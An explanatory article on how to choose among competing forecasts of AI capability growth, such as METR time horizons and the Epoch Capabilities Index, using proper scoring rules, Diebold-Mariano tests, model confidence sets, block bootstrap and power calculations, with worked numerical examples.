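# Choosing among competing forecasts of AI capability and risk when the data cannot rank them

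## Why the same record can support very different forecasts

A forecasting model is a rule that turns past data into numerical predictions. It can be a curve fitted to old test results, a set of equations about research effort and computing power, or a procedure for pooling experts' guesses. Such models are used to estimate, for example, when AI systems will handle a month of a programmer's work, or how likely a serious case of misuse is in a given year. Several models often match the record about equally well but give very different forecasts. Choosing just one of them then requires grounds other than the data. The alternative is to keep every model that the data have not shown to be worse than the others, and the main statistical procedure for doing so is the model confidence set.

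### Scoring a forecast

A loss is a number that scores how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known. The most familiar is squared error, the gap between forecast and outcome multiplied by itself. The choice of loss can change how forecasts rank. Suppose two people forecast the length of task an AI system will manage by December, one guessing 6 hours and the other 24, and the answer turns out to be 12. Squared error in hours gives the lower guess a loss of 36 and the higher one a loss of 144. Counted in doublings, each missed by one, so they tie. Counting in doublings is usually more sensible for a quantity that grows by multiplication, but the evaluator has to make that choice before ranking the forecasts.

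Probability forecasts need more care, since an event either happens or doesn't and a forecast of 70% is never simply right. A proper scoring rule is a loss under which forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For somebody who believes the chance is q, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects an error of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so can improve the expected score by exaggerating.

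A model with enough adjustable numbers (parameters) can fit every past data point, including random variation, and still forecast badly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared two models that predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task from the time the task takes a person. One model gives each of 26 AI systems its own slope, the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer, and the other uses the same slope for all 26. The model with separate slopes always fits the training data at least as well, because its slopes can all be set equal. Yet the shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures in cross-validation, which hides a fifth of the data at a time, fits each model to the rest and scores it on the hidden part. Extra flexibility can help, though. Nguyen and Fithian got even better results by replacing the straight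 line with a flexible curve shared by all the systems.

Winning this kind of cross-validation is no evidence about how fast AI systems will improve, because the hidden fifth comes from the same years as the rest of the data and the fitting does not use release dates. Testing a model's forecasts of improvement requires a backtest, which fits the model to data up to some past date and then scores its forecasts of what came after.

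### Two measures of AI capability

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined it as the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the probability of success p against task length t: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 2^(α/β). It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a system works alone; systems usually finish much faster than people. The latest entry in METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026 with a warning that measurements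 above 16 hours are unreliable on METR's current tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The error bars on time horizons are wide. In a note for METR, one of the horizon paper's main authors put them historically at about a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.5 is typical, with an estimate of 320 minutes and a 95% interval from 170 to 729 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision. The intervals widen as fewer tasks remain that systems fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check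 of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each AI system has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared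 with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra.

Those numbers can also change, because Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new results for other systems can shift a system's score. An earlier analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166, a difference of three points. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, credits with better-justified uncertainty. The method can estimate the probability that one system is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only 72% against Claude Opus 5.5. The results also depend on how perfect benchmark scores are treated, as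 Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

### Curve shapes

Under exponential growth the doubling time stays constant, so a horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every d months reaches H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. Under superexponential growth the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth, H₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−k), is an extreme version in which the doubling time falls to zero and the horizon grows to infinity as t approaches a finite date T. A saturating curve, usually logistic, starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off under a ceiling.

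METR fits an exponential curve, which matched the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. It argues against a logistic curve on different grounds, that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling but a weaker reason to think there is none, since a logistic curve well below its ceiling shows no sign of slowing either.

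There is also a case for the trend bending upward. The METR note accepts that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential, but there is little data on how sharply. In the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, changing the one parameter that governs this bend can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

The shape of the trend also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading systems rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. They also found that the time horizon tracks exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on that scale, so the same straight line becomes an exponential when converted into task lengths. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, and that without equal steps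 the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" has no firm meaning. This seems right about capability in general, but it is a weaker objection to forecasts of the time horizon itself, because METR will go on measuring it and the forecasts can be checked against the results.

### Two curves that agree for a year

Curves A and B both start at a time horizon of 1 hour. A is exponential and doubles every 4 months. B is superexponential, with a first doubling that takes 4.4 months and later doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before. B starts out slower but catches up by the third doubling, which it completes after 11.9 months, compared with 12 months for A.

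| Month | Curve A (hours) | Curve B (hours) | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 7% lower |
| 12 | 8 | 8.1 | 2% higher |
| 18 | 23 | 32 | 1.4 times |
| 24 | 64 | 179 | 2.8 times |
| 30 | 181 | 1,870 | 10 times |
| 36 | 512 | 74,000 | 145 times |

At 167 working hours to the month, A's figure for month 36 is about three months of one person's work and B's is about 37 years. B also can't extend past month 44, because its doubling times add up to 4.4/(1 − 0.9) = 44 months, with infinitely many doublings before then. Each doubling takes a tenth of the remaining time, which makes B a hyperbolic curve with T = 44 and k of about 6.6. Presumably something would break the trend before month 44, but the formula doesn't indicate what or when.

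During the first 12 months, the two curves are never more than about 7% apart, which is much less than the measurement error. At month 6, when the gap in that period is widest, an error bar of a factor of two around A's 2.8 hours runs from 1.4 to 5.7 hours, and B's 2.6 hours is well inside it. The curves do not differ by a factor of two until after month 21. Averaging would help if the errors were independent, but it would take about 85 readings at month 6 to shrink the error bar to the size of the gap.

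This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because much of the error is common to all the AI systems. If METR's human times are all too long by the same proportion, every horizon shifts by the same proportion and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but 10% is the whole difference between A's first doubling and B's. The choice of tasks can have a larger effect. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated a smaller group of systems, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

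### Three reasons why data fail to rank forecasts

Sometimes there are too few outcomes to rank the forecasts. The January 2026 revision covered 14 AI systems, of which 11 had been the best available at release. That is not much data for estimating a starting level, a growth rate and a bend. Even with perfect measurements, chance could still affect the estimates, because companies release systems at irregular intervals and progress comes in jumps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice its estimated horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the existing ECI trend. Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI's own contributions to research could be accelerating progress, but called the score "just one data point". More releases would reduce this problem.

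Testing more systems would not fix noisy measurement, because new systems face the same tasks. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high or too low, they mainly distort the results for the newest systems, and the curve bends even though the pace of progress did not change. Such noise can also make it unclear whether a forecast was right. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she judged her software forecasts much too conservative. METR considers readings above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, so those tasks can't show whether her 24-hour median was too low. Fixing this requires longer tasks and better human timings.

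Neither remedy helps when the outcomes that would distinguish the forecasts have not happened yet. Exact measurements from the first year would distinguish A from B, but not A from a curve C that copies A for 12 months and then doubles every 8 months, reaching 64 hours at month 36 instead of 512. Choosing between A and C requires an argument about causes, such as the one Cotra (2026) makes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She argues that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the acceleration could compound. But she also says that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and that the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A model fitted only to past horizons includes neither effect, although their relative strength determines whether the curve steepens or flattens after the last data point.

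## How a model confidence set is built

A model confidence set (MCS) is the result of a sequence of statistical tests on the losses of competing forecasts. These tests build on an older test that compares two forecasts at a time.

### Comparing two forecasts

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two sources of US inflation forecasts, a survey of professional forecasters and the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose that over some period the survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bonds 1.92. The survey did better, but some gap would be expected even if the two were equally accurate in the long run. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed a test of whether such a gap is larger than luck would usually produce.

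The test uses the loss differential d_t = L₁t − L₂t, which is one forecast's loss minus the other's on outcome t. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test may reject, is that the expected differential is zero. The statistic is the average differential divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / se(d̄)

If the null hypothesis is true and there are many forecasts, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In the inflation example, the gap is 0.12. If there are 100 independent forecasts and the differentials have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15 and DM is 0.8, which could easily be luck. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, DM is 2.4 and luck is an unlikely explanation. Differentials vary less when the two forecasts make similar errors, so a small gap between similar forecasts can be easier to detect than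 a larger gap between very different ones.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the calculation as essentially a t-statistic, made robust because successive differentials are often correlated. When someone forecasts a year ahead every month, for example, consecutive forecasts share eleven months of surprises, and a standard error that treats the differentials as independent will usually be too small. The usual correction adds the covariances between nearby differentials, but it can fail when data are scarce. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is frequently negative for forecasts several steps ahead, so the standard error, and therefore the t-statistic, cannot be computed.

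Because the test needs only the forecasts' errors, it works for surveys, market prices and expert judgement as well as for equations. It assumes that the differentials are stationary, meaning that their average stays the same, their variance is finite and above zero, and the correlation between any two depends only on how far apart in time they are. The losses themselves need not be stationary, because a surprise that makes both forecasts worse by the same amount cancels in the subtraction. The assumption fails when one forecast is better early on and the other later, as might happen with an exponential and a superexponential curve if the trend bends partway through the record. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) studies how to test average accuracy in that situation.

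Diebold insists that the test compares forecasts, not the models behind them. A model with the right structure can still forecast badly if there is too little data to estimate its parameters. For choosing between models, he prefers criteria that use the whole sample, because a backtest holds some of the data back and so loses information, which is a serious problem when the record is short. But he accepts that backtests are useful for learning how well different methods predicted in the past, which is usually what people want to know about a forecaster of AI progress.

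### Why many pairwise tests mislead

Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests. At the 5% level, each test has a one in twenty chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, calculate that 40 independent tests give at least one false finding with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Tests that share data are not independent, so the figure for real comparisons will differ, but running many tests still makes a false finding more likely.

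The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall level by the number of tests. With an overall level of 5% and 40 tests, each test uses a level of 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but many real differences will no longer be statistically significant. Holm's method is a little less strict. For K tests and an overall level of α, it sorts the p-values (the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed) and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on.

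Comparing every model only with the current leader reduces the number of tests, but the leader is ahead partly because of luck in the same data, which an ordinary t-test does not account for. Pairwise results can also be hard to combine. Model 1 may be significantly better than model 3, for example, with no significant difference between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. It is then unclear whether model 2 belongs with the best, and how likely any group chosen this way is to contain the best model.

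### The procedure

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, replaced the separate pairwise tests with a sequence of joint ones. They begin with a candidate set M₀. For any two candidates i and j, μ_ij is the expected value of i's loss minus j's, so a positive μ_ij means that i is worse. The set of best models is

M* = {i in M₀ : μ_ij ≤ 0 for every j in M₀}

M* often contains only one model, but it contains more if several tie for the lowest expected loss. Expected losses are unknown, so the procedure can only estimate M*.

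1. Start with M equal to the whole candidate set.
2. Test the null hypothesis that all the models in M have the same expected loss, that is, μ_ij = 0 for every pair. This is the equivalence test, and every round uses the same level α.
3. If the test does not reject the hypothesis, stop. The models still in M are the model confidence set, with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the test rejects it, remove one model according to an elimination rule and go back to step 2.

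The equivalence test and the elimination rule both use t-statistics. For each pair, with d̄_ij the average loss differential,

t_ij = d̄_ij / se(d̄_ij)

which is the Diebold-Mariano statistic again. The range statistic is the largest of these in absolute value:

T_R = max |t_ij| over all i and j in M

With this statistic, the elimination rule removes the model that has the largest t_ij against any rival. The alternative is the maximum statistic, which compares each model with the average of the group. If d̄_i· is model i's average loss minus the average loss of all the models in M, then

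t_i· = d̄_i· / se(d̄_i·) and T_max = max t_i· over all i in M

and the rule removes the model with the largest t_i·. Under either rule, the model that goes first need not have the highest average loss. An erratic model can have a large gap with an even larger standard error, and so outlast a model that is slightly but consistently worse than its rivals.

### An example with three models

The numbers in this example are invented, and models A, B and C are unrelated to the growth curves A, B and C discussed earlier. Each model has made 12 independent forecasts of the same outcomes. The standard error of each mean differential is the standard deviation of the individual differentials divided by √12.

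| Difference in loss | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.87 |
| C − B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.087 | 2.89 |
| C − A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.101 | 2.97 |

In the first round, the range statistic is 2.97. If the differentials are roughly normal, a single test of C against A would have a p-value of 0.013. The joint test uses the largest of three t-statistics, which is more likely to be high by chance, so its p-value must be larger. By the Bonferroni argument, it is at most three times as large, or 0.038, so the test rejects equal accuracy at both the 5% and the 10% level. C has the largest t-statistic against a rival, so it is eliminated.

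Only A and B remain in the second round. Their t-statistic is 0.87, with a p-value of about 0.40, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that they have equal expected loss. The procedure stops, and A and B form the model confidence set. Somebody who picked the model with the lowest average loss would have chosen A and discarded B, even though two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 40% of the time.

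At the 1% level, the first test would not reject, and all three models would stay in the set. Using the maximum statistic would not change the order in which models are eliminated here. C's average loss is 0.18 above the average of the three, for a t-statistic of 3.07, compared with −1.87 for B and −2.50 for A.

### Getting the p-values by resampling

Bonferroni is adequate for three models but very conservative for thirty, mainly because it ignores how strongly the comparisons overlap. The exact distribution of the largest t-statistic depends on the correlations between the models' losses, which are hard to estimate when there are many models and few outcomes. In *Appendix*, the supplement to their paper, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010) avoid estimating these correlations by using a block bootstrap, which creates artificial records by drawing repeatedly from the real one.

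Suppose there are 12 outcomes in time order, and the researcher chooses blocks of three. The computer draws a random starting point, say 5, and takes outcomes 5, 6 and 7. It then draws 11 and takes 11, 12 and 1, returning to the start after outcome 12. If the next two draws are 4 and 5, the artificial record consists of outcomes 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 1, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6 and 7. Keeping neighbours together preserves most of the correlation over time. The computer uses the same outcomes for every model, which preserves the correlation between models. It also uses the same artificial records in every round of elimination.

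For each artificial record, the computer finds each model's average loss and subtracts that model's real average loss. This makes the models equally good on average across the artificial records, as the null hypothesis requires, while leaving the random variation in place. It then calculates the range statistic for each record. The p-value of the equivalence test is the share of artificial records whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. (The supplement prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the paper has it right.)

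Hansen, Lunde and Nason used 1,000 artificial records in their simulations of forecast losses. Choosing the block length takes judgement. Blocks should be longer when the differentials are more persistent, but persistence is difficult to measure, so they advise trying several lengths and checking that the results hold. If the forecasts are independent, as in the three-model example, blocks of one are enough. Drawing more artificial records does not add information to the 12 observed outcomes.

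### Why repeated testing does not accumulate errors

In their main theorem, Hansen and colleagues prove that as the number of forecasts grows, the model confidence set contains all of the best models with probability at least 1 − α in the limit, and the probability that it contains any particular inferior model falls to zero. If there is only one best model, the probability that the set contains only that model approaches 1.

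Testing in sequence usually raises the risk of a false rejection, as running 40 pairwise tests does, but this procedure avoids the problem by stopping the first time a test fails to reject. Suppose three of ten candidates tie for best. With enough data, the first seven rounds remove the seven inferior models, and each rejection is correct because the models being tested do differ. A false rejection first becomes possible when only the three best remain. Because they are equally good, the test wrongly rejects with a probability of at most α. If it does not reject, the procedure ends. If it does, the procedure may go on to remove a second good model, but an error has already happened. The probability of at least one error is therefore the probability of the first one, which is at most α.

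With less data, the procedure might eliminate a good model before inferior ones. To limit this danger, Hansen and colleagues require coherency between the test and the elimination rule. The probability of rejecting and then removing one of the best models must be no greater than the probability of rejecting when all the models are equally good. The range and maximum statistics satisfy this condition with their own elimination rules, because the t-statistic that causes the rejection also identifies the model to remove. A test that adds up the evidence from all pairs would not be enough by itself, because it can reject due to many small differences without showing which model is inferior.

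When the data contain little information, the tests seldom reject and the set stays large. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength of the method and illustrate it with simulations of regression models. They gave some models the right predictor and others only substitutes, which in one version were closely correlated with the right one. When the models were judged on fit alone, a model with a single substitute stayed in the 90% set in 91% of samples of 50 observations, 55% of samples of 100, and almost no samples of 500. The best models, those with the right predictor, stayed in more than 99% of the time at every sample size.

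The theorem makes the same kind of assumption as the Diebold-Mariano test, that the differentials behave alike throughout the record. Backtests can violate it if they re-estimate the models on a growing sample, because the later forecasts then come from better-estimated models. Hansen and colleagues avoid this by estimating on a rolling window of fixed length. Nested models cause a related problem. In these, one model is a special case of the other, as an exponential curve is of a more general curve with an adjustable bend. If the bend is really zero, the two forecasts converge as the estimates improve, the variance of the differential shrinks towards zero, and the usual distribution of the t-statistic may no longer apply.

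If relative accuracy depends on circumstances, a forecaster can build a separate set for each. Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, adapt the procedure to select the best methods within a given economic regime, mainly for the stress tests that regulators require of financial risk models. The same idea could apply to periods of slower and faster AI progress, but it would leave even fewer outcomes in each.

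### Reading MCS p-values

A list of the models that remain in the set at one significance level doesn't show how close the others came to staying in. Hansen and colleagues therefore give each model an MCS p-value, the largest p-value from any equivalence test up to and including the round in which that model is next to be removed. A model is in the set at level α if its MCS p-value is at least α. The table below uses the figures from an illustration in their paper and adds two columns to show which models remain.

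| Order of elimination | p-value of that round's test | MCS p-value | Survives at 5%? | Survives at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 | yes | no |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 | yes | no |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 | yes | yes |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| … | … | … | … | … |
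| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |

At the 5% level, which gives a 95% confidence set, the first four tests reject and the fifth does not, so the procedure removes four models and stops. The sixth model stays in the set even though the p-value in its round is 0.04, because the procedure never reaches that round. At the 10% level, which gives a 90% confidence set, the first six tests reject and the seventh, with a p-value of 0.11, does not, so the set contains the seventh model and all those after it. Higher confidence gives a larger set, just as it gives a wider confidence interval.

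In the three-model example, the MCS p-values are at most 0.038 for C, about 0.40 for B and 1.00 for A. A's value is 1.00 by convention, because the last model left has no other model to be compared with. A p-value describes how unusual the data would be if the models were equally good, so these values don't mean that B has a 40% chance of being the best or that A is certain to be. To calculate the probability that a model is the best, a Bayesian would use the data to update prior probabilities for all the models. Hansen and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no priors, but without them it cannot produce such probabilities. MCS p-values are also unsuitable as weights for averaging the surviving forecasts.

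The 90% likewise describes the procedure. If researchers applied it to many fresh samples, the set would contain all the best models in at least about 90% of them. Survival is only weak evidence that a model is good, because the procedure removes a model only when there is significant evidence that it is worse than another. A bad model with a noisy record can survive alongside a good one, and the difference between two survivors may matter a great deal in practice.

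The procedure compares only the candidates it is given. If a researcher compares five exponential curves with different starting dates, "best" means the best of those five, and the resulting set contains no information about superexponential growth. The procedure also cannot distinguish between curves that agree throughout the record and separate afterwards, because their loss differentials are all zero and the t-statistic cannot be calculated.

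### The 2014 correction

*Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) reported a programming error that Niels Aka, a master's student, found while replicating the original paper's simulations. The paper described a test using the maximum statistic, the largest t_i·, but the code used the smallest t_i· while still eliminating the model with the largest.

In the three-model example, the largest t_i· is C's 3.07 and the smallest is A's −2.50. An unusually low value for A is evidence that A is better than the group's average, which is a good reason to doubt that all three are equally accurate. But it does not show that C in particular is inferior, since B could be just as bad. Except in special cases, the code's combination of test and elimination rule lacks coherency, so the set can miss the best models more often than it should.

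The error affects the paper's first set of simulations (section 5.1) and its comparison of US inflation forecasts (section 6.1). The original inflation results still circulate, including the finding that few models survived for 1970–1983 and nearly all of them for 1984–1996. These results came from the faulty code, so anyone citing them should first check the corrected tables. Hansen and colleagues repeated the work with both of the intended methods. The maximum statistic gave conservative results and rather large sets. The range statistic, which they now recommend, gave smaller sets that still contained the best models as often as they should.

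The regression simulations and the paper's other application had used the range statistic from the start, so their results still hold. The application concerns Taylor rules, equations that relate a central bank's interest rate to inflation and economic activity. Hansen and colleagues fitted 25 equations to quarterly US data from 1979 to 2006 and ranked them by three criteria. The first measures fit, with a correction for overfitting. The other two are versions of the standard criteria AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for complexity that is heavier in BIC.

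The equation with the best fit had two past values each of inflation and the output gap (how far output is from its trend). The best by AIC was the same equation with one past value of each, and the best by BIC used labour costs in place of the output gap. All three were in the 90% set under every criterion, and the sets contained 13 equations by fit, 13 by AIC and 10 by BIC. Every equation in these sets included the previous quarter's interest rate, and all 12 equations without it had MCS p-values of 0.01 or less. So the data strongly supported including last quarter's rate but gave much less evidence about which measure of economic activity to use. Reporting only the winner would have made both choices look equally well supported.

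Hansen and colleagues called it "somewhat disappointing" that as many as 13 equations survived. They could have eliminated more equations by tolerating a larger number of false rejections, but then the set would no longer contain the best models with the stated probability. The application also shows why an equation's p-value isn't the probability that it is the single best one. The p-values of the 13 equations that survived when compared by fit add up to 7.2, and such probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

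### Tests against a benchmark

Two earlier methods also compare many models at once, but they require a benchmark model chosen in advance. Halbert White's reality check, from 2000, tests the null hypothesis that no rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. Like the MCS, it uses a bootstrap and adjusts for the number of models, so if one of hundreds of rivals beats the benchmark by luck, the result should not be mistaken for a real improvement.

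Corradi and Distaso explain that the reality check has almost no power to detect a good model when the comparison includes enough poor ones. Adding a poor model doesn't change the test statistic, which depends only on the best rival, but it raises the critical value, because the null distribution treats every rival as if it were as good as the benchmark. If the comparisons were independent and equally noisy, a single rival would need a t-statistic of 1.64 to beat the benchmark at the 5% level, while the best of a hundred would need 3.28, even if the other 99 were far worse than the benchmark.

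Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem. It divides each difference by its standard error and, when computing the null distribution, leaves out rivals that did much worse than the benchmark. The cut-off is a t-statistic of −√(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of forecasts, which gives −1.35 for 12 forecasts. If B is the benchmark in the three-model example, C's t-statistic is −2.89, so the test leaves out C and compares only A with B. In *MulCom 3.0*, their software for this test and the MCS, Hansen, Lunde and Laurent describe the test as more powerful than the reality check. Corradi and Distaso caution that this cannot be shown to hold in every case.

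Both tests suit a researcher who has an established method and wants to know whether anything beats it. For forecasts of the time horizon, the benchmark could be METR's exponential trend. A rejection would mean that at least one other curve forecasts better, but it would not show which curves are among the best. A failure to reject would leave the exponential in place without showing how many others are just as good. A researcher can also use the MCS to test a benchmark, by checking whether it is in the set. Benchmark tests could also be used to build a set, by taking each of ten models as the benchmark in turn and keeping those that nothing significantly beats. But for 90% confidence in the result, each test would have to use a level of 1%, which greatly reduces its power.

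The result of a benchmark test can also depend on how the researcher defines the benchmark. The inflation studies that Hansen and colleagues revisited disagreed about whether the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, beats a forecast of no change. James Stock and Mark Watson found that it did, and Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that it did not. Stock and Watson's no-change forecast set inflation equal to last month's rate, while Atkeson and Ohanian's set it equal to the past year's. For consumer prices from 1984 to 1996, the root mean squared errors were 2.14 for the monthly version, 1.39 for the Phillips curve and 1.21 for the yearly version. The programming error does not affect these averages, because they do not involve the test. The conflict disappears when both versions are among the candidates, but the averages alone do not show whether the yearly version's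 lead over the Phillips curve is more than luck.

Corradi and Distaso also propose an alternative to the MCS that needs neither a benchmark nor a chosen confidence level. It eliminates any model that loses to another by a t-statistic of more than √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of forecasts. Hansen's test uses the same cut-off. As n grows, the probability of dropping a best model and the probability of keeping an inferior one both go to zero, whereas the MCS still drops a best model up to α of the time when several tie. With small samples the advantage is doubtful. At 12 forecasts the cut-off is only 1.35, and two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five. The cut-off reaches the conventional 1.96 only with more than 900 forecasts. In the three-model example, the rule eliminates C and keeps A and B, as the MCS does, but with a greater risk of dropping a model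 as good as the best.

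## How much data the method needs, and how little there is on AI

In the three-model example, model B stayed in the set because 12 forecasts were too few to show that its slightly higher loss was more than luck. How many would have been enough depends on power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. A common target is 80%. For two forecasts compared at the 5% level, that takes about

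n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84)σ/δ)²

independent forecasts, where δ is the true expected loss differential and σ is the standard deviation of the individual differentials. The 1.96 is the threshold that the t-statistic has to pass. The 0.84 puts the expected t-statistic far enough above the threshold that bad luck pulls it back under only one time in five.

If the true gap between A and B is the observed 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting it takes about 125 forecasts. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many. Model C trailed B by 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Detecting that gap takes about 11 forecasts, so 12 were enough to eliminate C. The table keeps the standard deviation at 0.20 and varies the number of forecasts. It assumes a normal distribution, which makes the smallest samples look slightly better than they are.

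| Independent forecasts | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 | Gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13% | 0.17 |
| 26 | 25% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 42% | 0.08 |
| 125 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 500 | over 99% | 0.025 |

The AI data belong in the top two rows. METR's January 2026 revision included 11 systems that set a record on release, over about three years. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg counts 26 systems in METR's results file up to April 2026, whether or not they set a record. At four record-setting systems a year, reaching 125 would take about 30 years. Faster releases would shorten the wait only if METR measured them, and METR warns that it may publish some results late and skip some releases because it lacks capacity.

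Comparing more models requires more forecasts. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for a 90% set would raise the threshold from 1.96 to 3.06 and the number of forecasts needed from 125 to about 240. The bootstrap usually needs fewer.

Waiting can help more than taking more readings, because rival growth curves move apart. The exponential and superexponential curves that agree for a year are an example. Suppose that the exponential is right, the loss is squared error in doublings, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. When the curves are g doublings apart, the loss differential has mean g² and standard deviation g, so the formula becomes n ≈ (2.8/g)². The test needs about 660 readings at month 6, when the gap is 0.109 doublings, but 32 at month 18 and only 4 at month 24.

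In regression simulations by Hansen and colleagues, a wrong model was harder to rule out when it closely resembled the right one. The right predictor explained half the variation in the outcome. When the wrong model used a substitute whose correlation with that predictor was 0.9, it survived in 91% of samples of 50. When the correlation was 0.3, it survived in 8.6% of samples of 50 and no samples of 100. The set-up implies that the wrong model's expected squared error is 19% higher than the right one's in the first case and 91% higher in the second, so the power formula gives about 180 observations for the first and 50 for the second. Two forecasts of AI progress that extrapolate the same few data points probably resemble the first case more than the second. The simulated observations were also independent and came from a relationship that never changed, conditions that an AI record cannot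 meet.

### When relative accuracy changes

The test assumes that the loss differentials are stationary, which fails if the candidates' relative accuracy changes. Suppose a straight-line forecast beats a curved one by 0.10 on each of eight outcomes, then the pace of progress changes and it loses by 0.20 on each of the next four. The average differential is zero, so the test detects no difference. Yet each forecast was clearly better for a time, and the recent period is probably the better guide to which will be more accurate next.

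AI progress may well have changed pace in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. Relative accuracy can shift in much longer records too. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compared a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters with a simple forecast of no change. The survey was significantly better at predicting the current quarter's Treasury bill rate over the 30 years from 1987 to 2016 and in the first ten of those years, but not in the last ten, so the 30-year result alone would not reveal that the recent evidence was weak.

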